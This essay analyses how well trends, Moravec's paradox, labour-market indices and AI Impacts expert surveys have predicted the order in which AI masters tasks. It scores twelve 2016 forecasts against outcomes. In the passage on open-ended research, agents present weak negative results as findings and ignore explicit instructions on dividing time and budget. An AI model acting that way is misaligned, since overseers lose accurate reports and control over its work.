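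The trends are even less useful for predicting the order in which people solve different problems. Chess programs improved smoothly, so they beat good amateurs before they beat grandmasters, but nobody could have predicted from that trend that Go would take programs much longer than chess.

To predict the order in which problems will be solved, a forecaster using trends needs a separate trend for each problem and the level at which each counts as solved. Suppose AI systems score 40% on one task and gain five points a year, and score 60% on another and gain two. If both tasks require 90%, the first is solved in ten years and the second in fifteen. If the second requires only 70%, it is solved in five years and comes first. The order depends on the required levels even though both trends are perfectly smooth. For the missile, a forecaster could calculate the required speed from the width of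 the ocean, but few AI tasks have a formula for the required score.

Progress can also be delayed for a long time without a jump in the trend. AI Impacts subtracts the years that have passed from the years of progress made, so a technology that stands still for a century and then makes a century's progress at once has a discontinuity of zero. People might have solved many harder problems during that century.

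## Reasoning before perception: Moravec's paradox

A forecaster cannot extrapolate a trend for a task that no AI system can yet do at all. The best-known rule for such tasks comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. If this pattern holds, machines will reason well long before they can see and handle things well.

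Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Natural selection has had about a billion years to refine the parts of the brain that sense and move, but by his estimate abstract thought is less than 100,000 years old. On this view, people find reasoning hard because their brains are bad at it, and they find seeing easy because their brains do an enormous amount of work unconsciously. In a later essay, *The Universal Robot*, he estimated that a computer would need a billion computations per second, the full power of a leading supercomputer of the time, just to match the circuits in the retina that detect edges and motion.

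Lack of computing power may explain why machine perception lagged in 1988, but it explains little of the lag today. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) estimates that the whole brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second, about as many as a single H100, a chip widely used for AI.

### Erdil's evolutionary account

In his essay for Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, Ege Erdil says he thinks Moravec was partly right, but that a skill's age is not enough to explain how hard it is for machines. Basic communication is old, for example, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do.

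His own account starts with the size of the genome. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and recording the strength of each one in a single byte would take 100 terabytes. The human genome has about three billion base pairs. At two bits each, they hold at most 750 megabytes (Erdil says 400), less than 1/100,000 of the space needed to record the synapse strengths. Evolution therefore cannot have passed on finished skills, apart from some basic instincts. It could only shape the brain's layout and learning methods, and each person has to learn the rest.

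Erdil then compares this learning with AI training. A person lives for roughly a billion seconds before the age of 30, so the brain learns using 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations. Leading AI systems use more operations than that in training, and far more data. If they learned as efficiently as the brain, they would outperform people at everything. They don't, so the brain must have better methods for some tasks. It doesn't have better methods for every task, since a language model can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them.

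The brain should have its best methods for skills that are both old and valuable for survival and reproduction. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Communication does not, because an animal gains little from being good at it when the rest of its species is bad at it. The kind of reasoning that sets people apart from chimpanzees is too recent.

Skills that natural selection has favoured strongly for a long time should also vary little from person to person. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as someone else's, but one mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another. People tend to judge how hard a task is by how far the best performers surpass everyone else, so they think chess is harder than walking. Erdil concludes that AI systems should automate a task sooner when there is a bigger gap between the median person and the best after equal training. He treats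 this gap as one signal among many, but it could be useful because researchers can measure it before any AI system can do the task.

The gap is hard to measure fairly, though. One reader objected that hardly anyone could learn to do what Olympic gymnasts do. Another replied that evolution selected for walking and running, not gymnastics. An ordinary 30-year-old could walk a marathon in about nine hours, 4.5 times as long as the fastest runners take, but would not beat a chess champion even with 4.5 times as long to think. This comparison judges the marathon by a ratio of times but chess by who wins. If winning were the standard for both, the ordinary person would lose the marathon too. A small gap may also mean only that the test was too easy. Nearly everyone can pour a glass of water, so a test of pouring would show almost no difference between people.

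### Checking Erdil's predictions

Erdil expected AI to automate four kinds of work, partly or fully, before others:

- the abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, including AI research
- software engineering
- art that requires no physical skill, such as novels, music and digital pictures
- much of senior management, where he expected AI to make managers more productive rather than replace them

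He expected car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to resist automation for longer, because their work requires dexterity. He did not think working in person was enough to protect a job, since teachers and pharmacists work in person without needing much dexterity.

Mathematics has gone as he expected. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (Wang, Insulla and Montanari, 2026) cites recent AI solutions of long-standing open problems as a sign that the latest systems are comparable to highly skilled researchers. AI research has only partly gone as he expected. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents two research projects. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the papers they wrote were not good enough to publish. Their success at the engineering also supports his prediction about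 software, as does the factoring of RSA-260, in which coding agents adapted the programs.

The prediction about art was safe, since companies were already selling programs that generated pictures and songs when Erdil wrote. He didn't specify what would count as automating a novelist. The prediction about management looks the weakest of the four. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested left more than half of one budget unspent and ignored explicit instructions about how to divide their time, which would be serious faults in a manager.

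The broad order has held so far, but evolution may not be the reason. Language models were already writing code and solving mathematics problems in December 2024, so a forecaster who assumed they would keep improving would have produced much the same list. Erdil argues against extrapolating from current abilities in Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story*. To test his theory against extrapolation, we need cases where the two lead to different predictions, and robotics provides some.

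### Robots in late 2026

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson set 15 household challenges for robots, such as turning a sock inside out and opening a lock with a key, and graded them bronze, silver and gold. He expected the hardest to take a year or more. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, a robot from the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within months. Holson had thought home robots were at least 15 years away, and he now says at least six.

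Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that the robot's average success rate was only 52%. Holson warned that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make it fail. He had rated using a key (gold) as harder than making a peanut butter sandwich (silver), but the company's engineers thought the sandwich was harder. So experts can disagree even about which of two similar tasks is harder.

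Later results are mixed at best. In September 2026 the company Figure announced that its robots had completed 56% of trials that involved tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes they had never been in. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* adds that buyers of a rival home robot, 1X's NEO, can schedule remote help from a human for unfamiliar or complicated chores.

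In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis had nine language models control a simulated humanoid robot, with separate software to keep it balanced. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that all nine earned full marks for finding their way around a warehouse. None got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 dishwasher trials they placed only five dishes in the rack. The main problem was grasping. Whenever a model put a box on a shelf, it had squeezed the box between the robot's palms without closing the fingers.

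Erdil's broad prediction about physical work has held too, since robots that succeed at folding towels only half the time are a long way from replacing plumbers. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that the best robot hands are now at least as dexterous as human hands, and that the average price of the Chinese maker Unitree's humanoids fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025. But part of the remaining problem is reliability, because doing a task once is much easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years.

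The order in which robots gained skills fits the evolutionary account less well. Fortune (2025) reported from a conference that many robots that can do a backflip still struggle to climb stairs or pick up a glass of water. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, robots sprinted at superhuman speeds, according to The Business Times' *'My ultimate dream is a bit like The Matrix'*. Animals ran and navigated for hundreds of millions of years before any had hands like ours. If older skills were harder to automate, machines should have learned to grasp before they learned to run or navigate. They should also have learned language before vision, because language is a much newer skill. But by Erdil's own account, programs could outline the cats in a photograph as well as people do by the 2010s, before chatbots could hold a fluent conversation.

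A shortage of data explains more of this. The internet is full of text and labelled pictures, but people don't post instructions on how to move an arm while scrubbing a greasy pan. Physical Intelligence explains Moravec's paradox this way, and tested part of the idea. Given the same training on the challenges, a model with no earlier training on robot data completed none of them. In a similar comparison by Figure, the success rate was 56% with a large dataset of human behaviour and 9% without it. Both companies were testing their own products. Erdil could also reply that robots need so much data because the brain has better learning methods for movement. Even so, it is much easier for a forecaster to count hours of recorded robot data than to measure how strongly evolution selected for a skill.

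Physical work is not always hard for machines. About five million industrial robots were operating in factories worldwide in 2025, most of them in places where engineers control what the robot will encounter, whereas a plumber can't control what is behind a wall.

### Schaal's index of 19,000 work tasks

Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, turned Erdil's account into scores for the whole American labour market. He had three language models read about 19,000 descriptions of work tasks from O\*NET, a US government database, and rate each from 0 to 2 on four factors, with 2 the easiest to automate:

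- performance variance (PV), how much trained workers differ in doing the task
- data abundance (DA), how many digital examples of the task exist
- tacit knowledge (TK), with high scores for tasks that need little experience that is hard to put into words
- algorithmic gap (AG), with high scores where the human brain has little advantage

A task's score is the average of the four, and an occupation's score is the average over its tasks, with core tasks counting double:

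E = Σ w · (PV + DA + TK + AG)/4 / Σ w

Here w is 2 for a core task and 1 for any other. If an occupation had one core task scoring 1.5 and one other task scoring 0.6, its exposure would be (2 × 1.5 + 0.6) / 3 = 1.2.

Online merchants, logistics analysts, graphic designers, market research analysts and pharmacy technicians ranked as the most exposed, though Schaal suspects the models' rating of pharmacy technicians is wrong. Riggers, power-line installers and quarry workers who split rock were among the least exposed. By broad category, management, STEM (technical occupations) and the sciences ranked highest, and maintenance, agriculture and construction ranked lowest.

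Schaal found a correlation of 0.72 between his index and one that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024, based on whether a language model could halve the time a task takes. He treats this as validation of his method because his instructions to the models were completely different. The agreement suggests that the ratings do not depend much on the wording of the instructions. But neither index records when tasks were automated, so the correlation cannot show that either has the order of automation right. Both also use language models to rate the same O\*NET descriptions, so they would share any mistaken assumptions about work built into those models.

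The index's agreement with Erdil is even weaker evidence, because Schaal wrote much of Erdil's theory into the models' instructions. Schaal told the models to give tasks that involve a lot of physical manipulation low scores for the algorithmic gap, and used plumbing repairs as an example of a zero. The example of a task with abundant data was debugging software. Schaal acknowledges that these examples may have influenced the results.

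Agreement between indices can be weak evidence that they are accurate. Indices made at about the same time tend to agree with one another, but Schaal's scores are negatively related to those of three indices from before the era of large language models. Presumably each generation reflects the technology of its day. Schaal hopes that a theory will date less quickly than a list of current abilities, but only later records of which tasks AI took over, and when, can test that. One early sign is that Anthropic's experiment with an AI system as an online merchant, the occupation at the top of his list, gave mediocre results.

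### Narayanan's selection argument

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, rejects Moravec's paradox. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (January 2026), he argues that nobody ever tested it and that it cannot predict which problems will be hard for AI. In his view, AI researchers leave out dull tasks that are easy for both people and machines, and rarely discuss tasks that neither can do, such as predicting stock prices, identifying hit songs or deciphering ancient scripts that nobody can read, so they focus on the tasks on which people and machines differ.

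Invented numbers show how strong this effect can be. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, and researchers discuss only 120 of them:

| | AI can do it | AI cannot do it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 600 tasks, 10 discussed | 50 tasks, all discussed |
| Hard for people | 50 tasks, all discussed | 300 tasks, 10 discussed |

We can score human difficulty as a guide to what AI can do by looking at every pair of an easy and a hard task in which AI can do only one. The hit rate is the share of these pairs in which AI can do the easy task. In the full list, AI can do the easy task in 600 × 300 = 180,000 pairs and the hard one in 50 × 50 = 2,500, so the hit rate is 0.99. Among only the tasks that researchers discuss, the counts are 10 × 10 = 100 and 2,500, and the hit rate falls to 0.04, which wrongly suggests that human difficulty is a very poor guide.

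The argument shows that a list of striking examples is poor evidence for the paradox, but it does not show that human difficulty is a good guide to machine difficulty. The result depends on how many tasks of each kind exist, and nobody knows how to count them. For example, counting every simple sum as a separate task would add thousands of easy tasks. A forum post with a similar argument, *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, concludes that human and machine difficulty have little or no correlation, rather than a negative or a strongly positive one.

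Forecasters also care only about the tasks AI cannot do yet. In the example there are 350 of these, 50 easy for people and 300 hard, and the table doesn't show which will be solved next. The popular form of the paradox implies that AI will be able to do scientific research before it can fold clothes. Narayanan's argument removes a reason to believe this, but it doesn't support the opposite order.

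Readers of AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter that carried the essay, raised other objections. One wrote that the paradox was never meant to cover every task. Another complained that Narayanan used "hard" both for tasks that are difficult to learn and for tasks that are only slow or tedious, such as searching the web by hand. A third thought the real contrast was between abstractions and physical reality, since 32 bytes can describe a chess position but no practical amount of data can fully describe a flower.

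Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. The programs that Moravec admired in the 1980s reasoned well only in closed worlds with fixed rules, such as a table of blocks to be stacked. Reasoning about the real world requires common sense, which believers in the paradox consider hard for machines. Narayanan suspects that a machine couldn't learn abstract reasoning without the older abilities it depends on. If so, its recent evolution doesn't make it easy.

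Narayanan thinks the paradox misleads people by making superhuman reasoning seem imminent and household robots seem safely distant. Computer vision was a standard example of a hard problem until deep learning transformed it around 2012. Holson's revised estimate suggests that the warning about robots was sound. But Narayanan also argues that society doesn't need to predict breakthroughs, because new technologies spread slowly enough for people to adapt to the ones they know are coming. One reader asked how people would know which ones are coming without a prediction.

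### Measuring difficulty for people and machines

Since Narayanan wrote, researchers have begun to compare human and machine difficulty on the same tasks. Wang and colleagues gave people and three AI models 100 puzzles, 20 each of five kinds. They measured difficulty by how long people took and how many tokens (pieces of text) the models generated while reasoning.

Within each kind of puzzle, the ones that were harder for people tended to be harder for models too, with average correlations between 0.59 and 0.72. But across all 100 puzzles, the correlations were negative, from −0.51 to −0.32. Arithmetic puzzles were the hardest for people and the easiest for every model, while mazes were the hardest for models and easier than average for people.

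Both results can be true at once. Suppose arithmetic puzzles take people 60 to 90 seconds and a model 100 to 200 tokens, while mazes take people 20 to 40 seconds and the model 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. Within each kind, the puzzles that take people longer can also take the model more tokens. But every arithmetic puzzle takes people longer than any maze and takes the model fewer tokens.

A commenter on the forum post had suggested that this might happen because each kind of task has its own scale of difficulty, and the range from easy to very hard for people covers only a small part of it. On a scale of 0 to 10, people might find object recognition easy at 8 and difficult at 9, but symbol manipulation easy at 0.5 and very difficult at 1.5. A machine that reached 5 on both scales would manipulate symbols far better than any person but fail to recognise objects that everyone can easily identify.

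Two other studies found a similar split. *CogToM* (2026) tested whether language models can work out what other people think and perceive. Models mostly did better on the kinds of question that human experts agreed about more, but they scored below 30% on questions about perception, where the experts agreed completely. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer. Of the tasks that would take people over two hours, 76.3% were hard for agents, but so were 44.4% of those that would take under half an hour. Only 11.1% of these shorter tasks were easy for agents, which the study attributes to the demands of reading and using a screen.

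None of these studies comes close to covering all tasks, and Wang and colleagues compared effort, not success, because both people and models could reliably solve their puzzles. Still, the results suggest a more limited rule than either Moravec's or its opposite. How hard people find tasks is a fair guide to the order of tasks of the same kind, but a poor one across different kinds. The reverse was true of critical temperature, which separated the groups of gases well but failed to order the gases within one of them.

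### Open-ended reasoning

Narayanan's most testable claim is that AI cannot yet replace human experts at open-ended reasoning, in fields such as law or scientific research. He suggests that one reason may be that answers in these fields can't be checked quickly and easily. A chess program can play millions of games, each with a clear result, but there is no immediate way to tell which of millions of computer-written legal arguments are good. In medicine, AI may be limited by how much people know.

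Kirgis and colleagues tested the claim for AI research. They gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the AI model, and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, giving overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

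The agents had proposed ideas close to those in the original work, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach. They also had other AI systems review their drafts over dozens of rounds. These systems never recommended acceptance and identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Since they had this criticism, a lack of feedback cannot be the whole explanation.

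This supports Narayanan, though he co-wrote the paper, and two projects are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way. Anthropic and OpenAI have both since released newer models.

The successes in mathematics count against a broad reading of his claim, because open problems in mathematics are as hard for people as most scientific research and nobody supplies the method in advance. These problems differ from the two AI projects because mathematicians can check a proof line by line. The contrast therefore fits his suggestion about checking better than it fits Moravec's division between reasoning and perception. Neither result bears on law or medicine, where experts often disagree about what a good answer is.

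## What experts expected AI to do first

People who build AI systems might rank tasks better than a general rule about human abilities does, because they know things the rule leaves out, such as which methods are improving and which have stalled. By forecasting when AI will manage each of several tasks, they also record how difficult they think each one is before anyone knows the outcome.

The most detailed record of this kind comes from surveys that AI Impacts has run since 2016. For the first, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them answered in May and June 2016. The survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), asked among other things when 32 tasks, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems, would become feasible for AI.

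The task descriptions are fairly precise. A laundry robot must fold as well and as fast as the median employee of a clothing store. A program that plays Atari video games must beat professional game testers at all of them without game-specific knowledge. Each respondent gave three points for a task, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, averaged the curves, and used the year when the average reached 50% as the forecast.

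### Who answered, and how the wording mattered

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), widened the sample to six publication venues, received 2,778 responses and extended the list to 39 tasks. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to.

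The latest round is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts gathered the answers in December 2024, so they were well over a year old when published. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% led to a response. Researchers at the leading AI companies, who would know most about what the newest systems are close to being able to do, are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

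A low response rate can distort a survey's results if the people who don't respond hold different views. One reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who worry little about the risks of AI had not opened the 2023 survey. That would bias the answers about risk most, and it is less obvious why it would change whether respondents expect AI to do laundry or play poker first. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. General optimism would make every date too early but not necessarily change the order of the tasks.

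The wording of a question greatly affects the dates experts give. In 2023, half the respondents named the year by which an event would have a given probability, and half gave the probability that it would happen by a given year. The two questions are logically equivalent. But for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, which AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence, the median forecast was 17 years with the first question and 34 with the second. Grace and colleagues don't know which is more accurate, so they gave both equal weight. If the wording doubled every date, the order of the tasks would stay the same.

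Another effect of wording does concern the order of events. AI Impacts also asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Since an occupation consists of tasks, this should happen at about the same time as high-level machine intelligence, or earlier. Yet respondents as a group expected it 77 years after high-level machine intelligence in 2016, and 56 years after it in 2024 (2098, compared with 2042). Some may have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines rather than when the machines would be capable of the work.

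Even so, people who disagree strongly about dates can agree about order. In 2016, respondents who had studied in North America expected high-level machine intelligence in 74 years, and those who had studied in Asia expected it in 30. When asked about four occupations, both groups and the Europeans expected AI to be able to replace truck drivers and retail salespeople first, then surgeons, and AI researchers last. The only difference was that the Asian group put retail slightly ahead of trucks. This agreement shows that the surveys measure a shared opinion about difficulty, but that opinion could still be wrong.

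### Scoring twelve forecasts from 2016

To test the 2016 ranking fairly, we need a list of tasks that nobody chose with the outcomes in mind. We can use the 18 tasks, out of 32, that Grace and colleagues plotted in a chart, because they chose the ones that a short label could describe accurately. Five of the 18 have no clear public test that would show when AI first succeeded: telephone banking, reading aloud like a voice actor, explaining one's moves in a game, writing a song good enough for the Top 40, and writing a novel good enough for the best-seller list. Success is also hard to judge for a sixth task, building a robot that beats the fastest runners over five kilometres of city streets, but for a different reason, discussed below.

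The table lists the other twelve in the order the experts expected AI to achieve them. Each forecast is the number of years from 2016 until the experts thought there was a 50% chance that AI would have done so.

| Task | Forecast (years) | Expected by | First achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new levels of Angry Birds | 3.0 | 2019 | open |
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 | 2020 | 2019 |
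| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 5.6 | 2022 | open |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | 6.0 | 2022 | open (disputed) |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise as well as a typical person | 7.8 | 2024 | 2022–23 |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 8.0 | 2024 | 2022–23 |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 8.4 | 2024 | open |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 8.8 | 2025 | 2020 |
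| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 9.6 | 2026 | 2022–23 |
| Beat the best Go players after no more practice games than they have had | 17.6 | 2034 | open |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 33.8 | 2050 | 2025 |
| Routinely prove new theorems fit for top journals | 43.4 | 2059 | open (disputed) |

The twelve tasks form 66 pairs. Eighteen of these can't be ordered, 15 because neither task has been solved and three because speech, translation and essays were solved too close together. In the remaining 48 pairs, the task that experts expected earlier was solved first 26 times. That is a pairwise hit rate of 0.54 and a Kendall's tau of 0.08, hardly better than guessing.

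Scoring only the tasks that AI has achieved would lead to the opposite conclusion. Those six tasks give 12 pairs that can be ordered, and the experts ordered 10 correctly, a hit rate of 0.83. They were much worse at recognising which tasks AI would still not have achieved ten years later. Angry Birds and StarCraft account for 11 of the 22 reversed pairs, and the two robot tasks, laundry and LEGO, account for another 8.

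Some of the reversals are too small to count as errors. Some tasks, including StarCraft, had as few as 24 respondents, so the difference between 5.6 years for laundry and 6.0 for StarCraft means little. If we count only pairs in which one forecast is at least twice as long as the other, the experts ordered 19 of 27 correctly, or 0.70. All eight errors involve either Angry Birds or the Putnam contest.

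Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the fitting and averaging also require judgement. Different choices would move the dates and might change the order of tasks with similar forecasts, but they would be very unlikely to put the Putnam contest ahead of laundry.

### Disputed results

The poker program Pluribus, built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, beat elite professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2019. It did not enter the World Series of Poker, a tournament with thousands of players, rising stakes and a large element of luck. The survey question was about playing well enough to win, so 2019 is a reasonable date. If poker were counted as open until a program won the tournament, the hit rate would fall to 0.38.

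StarCraft is the reverse case. In October 2019 DeepMind announced that its program AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players. But the task was to beat the best players at least half the time, and AlphaStar had not shown that it could. DeepMind then moved on to other problems. Counting StarCraft as achieved in 2019 raises the hit rate to 0.64.

Angry Birds, in which players knock down towers with a catapult, probably remains unsolved more from lack of effort than from difficulty. Small academic teams have entered programs in an annual competition, and there is no well-known victory over the best human players, but no leading laboratory has treated the game as a major target. Experts were asked when the task would become *feasible*, and a laboratory that could beat professionals at poker might have managed Angry Birds in a year if it had tried. RSA-170 was similarly neglected, and people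 left it unfactored for years after they had factored larger numbers. Excluding Angry Birds raises the hit rate to 0.62, and also counting StarCraft as achieved raises it to 0.74.

The dates for language tasks are approximate because no single test covers them. OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper appeared in September 2022, ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 received the top grade on the Advanced Placement exam in American history, a high-school exam that includes essays. Machine translation between English and French was arguably as good as an amateur's years earlier, but the survey question covered most types of text and most popular languages.

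In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the problems from the 2024 Putnam, a six-hour contest for university students in North America. The best student had scored 90. The model used far more computing than an ordinary query and did not sit the exam under its normal conditions, but it met the standard about 25 years earlier than the experts had expected.

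Whether AI has reached the milestone of proving publishable theorems is harder to settle. AI systems have solved open mathematical problems, as Wang and colleagues noted, but the survey asked for a system that does so routinely, without help, and also comes up with the theorems. If this milestone counts as achieved in 2026, the hit rate drops to 0.49, because AI would have reached it before robots could fold shirts as fast as a shop assistant.

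Adding the five-kilometre race to the list makes little difference to the hit rate, which is 0.55 if the race counts as won in 2026 and 0.57 if it counts as open. Robots sprinted at superhuman speeds in a stadium in August 2026, but the race is five kilometres through a city.

### Wrong dates and wrong order

The 2016 survey was more accurate about average timing than about the order in which AI would achieve the tasks. By 2026, nine of the twelve tasks had reached their 50% dates, by which experts gave AI an even chance of achieving them. AI had achieved five of those nine, about as many as good forecasts would produce. Experts were too optimistic about robots and some games and too pessimistic about language. These errors roughly cancelled out, so the average looked reasonable even though the experts had little idea which five of the nine would come first.

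The errors vary too much to correct with one adjustment. Poker arrived about on time, essays about three years early, Atari five years early and the Putnam 25 years early. Laundry is at least four years late. Moving every forecast earlier would make the dates for mathematics more accurate and those for robots less accurate, and it would not correct the predicted order.

In later rounds, the forecast dates moved, but the order of the hardest tasks changed little. AI Impacts kept almost all the questions the same, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so changes in wording cannot explain much of the movement. Between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT became famous, forecasts moved earlier for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks and later for 11. The average shift was one year, compared with thirteen years for high-level machine intelligence.

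Some of the change between rounds may come from different people answering. To compare the same people over time, *Forecasting AI Progress Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (2022) recontacted 2016 respondents three years later and obtained 49 matched responses. This sample is useful for studying how individuals change their minds, but it is too small to rank 32 tasks when each person sees only some of them.

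In 2023, survey respondents expected AI to be able to wire a new house in 17 years, write a high-quality machine learning paper in 19, and prove publishable theorems in 22. The forecast for theorems had moved from 2059 to 2045, but it was still later than the forecast for every other task on the list except solving long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize problems (27 years). A year later, Erdil expected AI to do mathematics well before physical trades. AI has not clearly achieved any of these tasks, but it has come much closer to producing publishable mathematics than robots have to wiring a house.

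Experts also disagree with one another about the hardest tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 panel in which a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30%. Averaging such opinions into a single date hides the disagreement.

### Three predictions about the limits of machines

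Three well-known predictions used a general principle to separate what computers could do from what they could not. One came from the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, who argued in *The New Division of Labor* (2004) that computers would take over work that people can describe in rules, such as bookkeeping, and leave people the work that depends on recognising patterns or on complex communication. They found it hard to imagine, for example, anyone writing down the rules for turning left across oncoming traffic, because a driver takes in so much at once.

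In March of that year, the best vehicle in DARPA's first desert race for driverless cars covered about seven miles of a roughly 140-mile course. By October 2010 Google had announced that its cars had driven 140,000 miles with only occasional human control, and technology writers began to cite the left-turn prediction as a famous mistake. But Google's cars carried safety drivers, and its sister company Waymo didn't open a fully driverless taxi service to the public until 2020, in Phoenix. Read as a claim that computers would never drive in traffic, the prediction failed within a couple of decades, but it was largely right about the order, since software had taken over much of bookkeeping long before any company could send an empty car through traffic.

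Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University knew about Google's cars when they wrote *The Future of Employment* (2013), so they used a looser test. They and a group of machine learning researchers labelled 70 occupations by asking whether people could specify the tasks well enough for the best current equipment to do them, given large amounts of data. A task counts as specified if people can say what success is, even if nobody can write rules for achieving it. Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical model on those labels, using nine measures of how much dexterity, creativity and social skill a job needs, and applied it to 702 occupations.

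Frey and Osborne's model put 47% of American jobs at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. It gave restaurant cooks a 96% probability and roofers 90%, but graphic designers only 8%, and software developers and writers about 4% each. So far, AI has made far more progress on drawing, programming and writing than on cooking or roofing. These are some of the clearest misses, and other estimates look better, such as 99% for telemarketers. Frey and Osborne did not forecast dates. They estimated whether whole occupations could be automated, and AI has not fully taken over any of the six mentioned here, so this comparison covers only progress on tasks.

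The third prediction is a rule of thumb from the AI researcher Andrew Ng. In *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now* (2016), written for business readers, he proposed that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought. His seven examples included deciding whether a photograph contains a face, transcribing an audio clip, and using a car's sensors to find the positions of other cars.

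All seven examples are now ordinary commercial uses of machine learning, but some already were when the table was published, so it was more a description than a forecast. Some of its tasks also don't fit the rule, because a typical person cannot translate a long English sentence into French in a second, or tell that quickly whether a borrower will repay a loan.

Ng's rule doesn't imply that AI can't do tasks that take people more than a second of thought. Anyone who read it that way would have been surprised by AI's essays in 2022 and its performance on the Putnam math competition in 2025. The rule also applies only to mental tasks, not to physical ones such as picking up a glass.

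### Whether the misses share a cause

All three predictions assumed that the leading method of the day would remain the leading method. Levy and Murnane thought driving looked impossible to automate when people had to write a program's rules by hand. By 2013, programs could learn from large sets of data to meet a stated goal. This made driving look possible but gave no obvious way to write a novel, because nobody could state the goal. Ng's pairs of inputs and outputs describe supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have labelled. Large language models instead learned mainly by predicting the next piece of text, which needs no labels, and turned out to be useful for essays, code and mathematics.

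The 2016 survey shows signs of the same assumption. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March, two months before the survey opened, and three of the four tasks that experts expected soonest were games. The experts who forecast in 1990 and 2002 when board games would be solved ranked them much more accurately, and the methods for solving such games changed little over the years their forecasts covered.

But dependence on current methods doesn't explain all of the forecasts. Atari games were the standard test of the method behind many of the new game-playing programs, yet respondents expected success at Atari games later than in speech or translation. Folding laundry came third on the list, although no method of 2016 was close to doing it reliably. Respondents may have expected it early because people find it easy.

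The same habit would explain why they put mathematics last. If they had only been extrapolating from current methods, the place of mathematics on the list should have changed when language models arrived. The predicted dates did become earlier in 2023, but publishable theorems stayed near the end. When asked to name an occupation that AI would automate among the last, respondents most often chose one in computing or mathematics (91 answers), ahead of the sciences (77) and health care (56). Computing and mathematics are close to their own jobs, so they know from experience how hard such work is for people. They may know much less about what an electrician does.

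Forecasters who extrapolate from current methods should ask what a new method could make easy, though they may not be able to know this in advance. Ranking tasks by how hard people find them is an easier mistake to notice, and Erdil's alternative to extrapolation is partly an attempt to avoid it.

### How much past forecasts can teach

In *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* (2016), Luke Muehlhauser, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, warned against drawing strong lessons from old forecasts. He found that optimism was highest from 1956 to about 1973, though later writers exaggerated how widespread it was. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as something to expect within a few decades. The commercial excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about programs for narrow uses.

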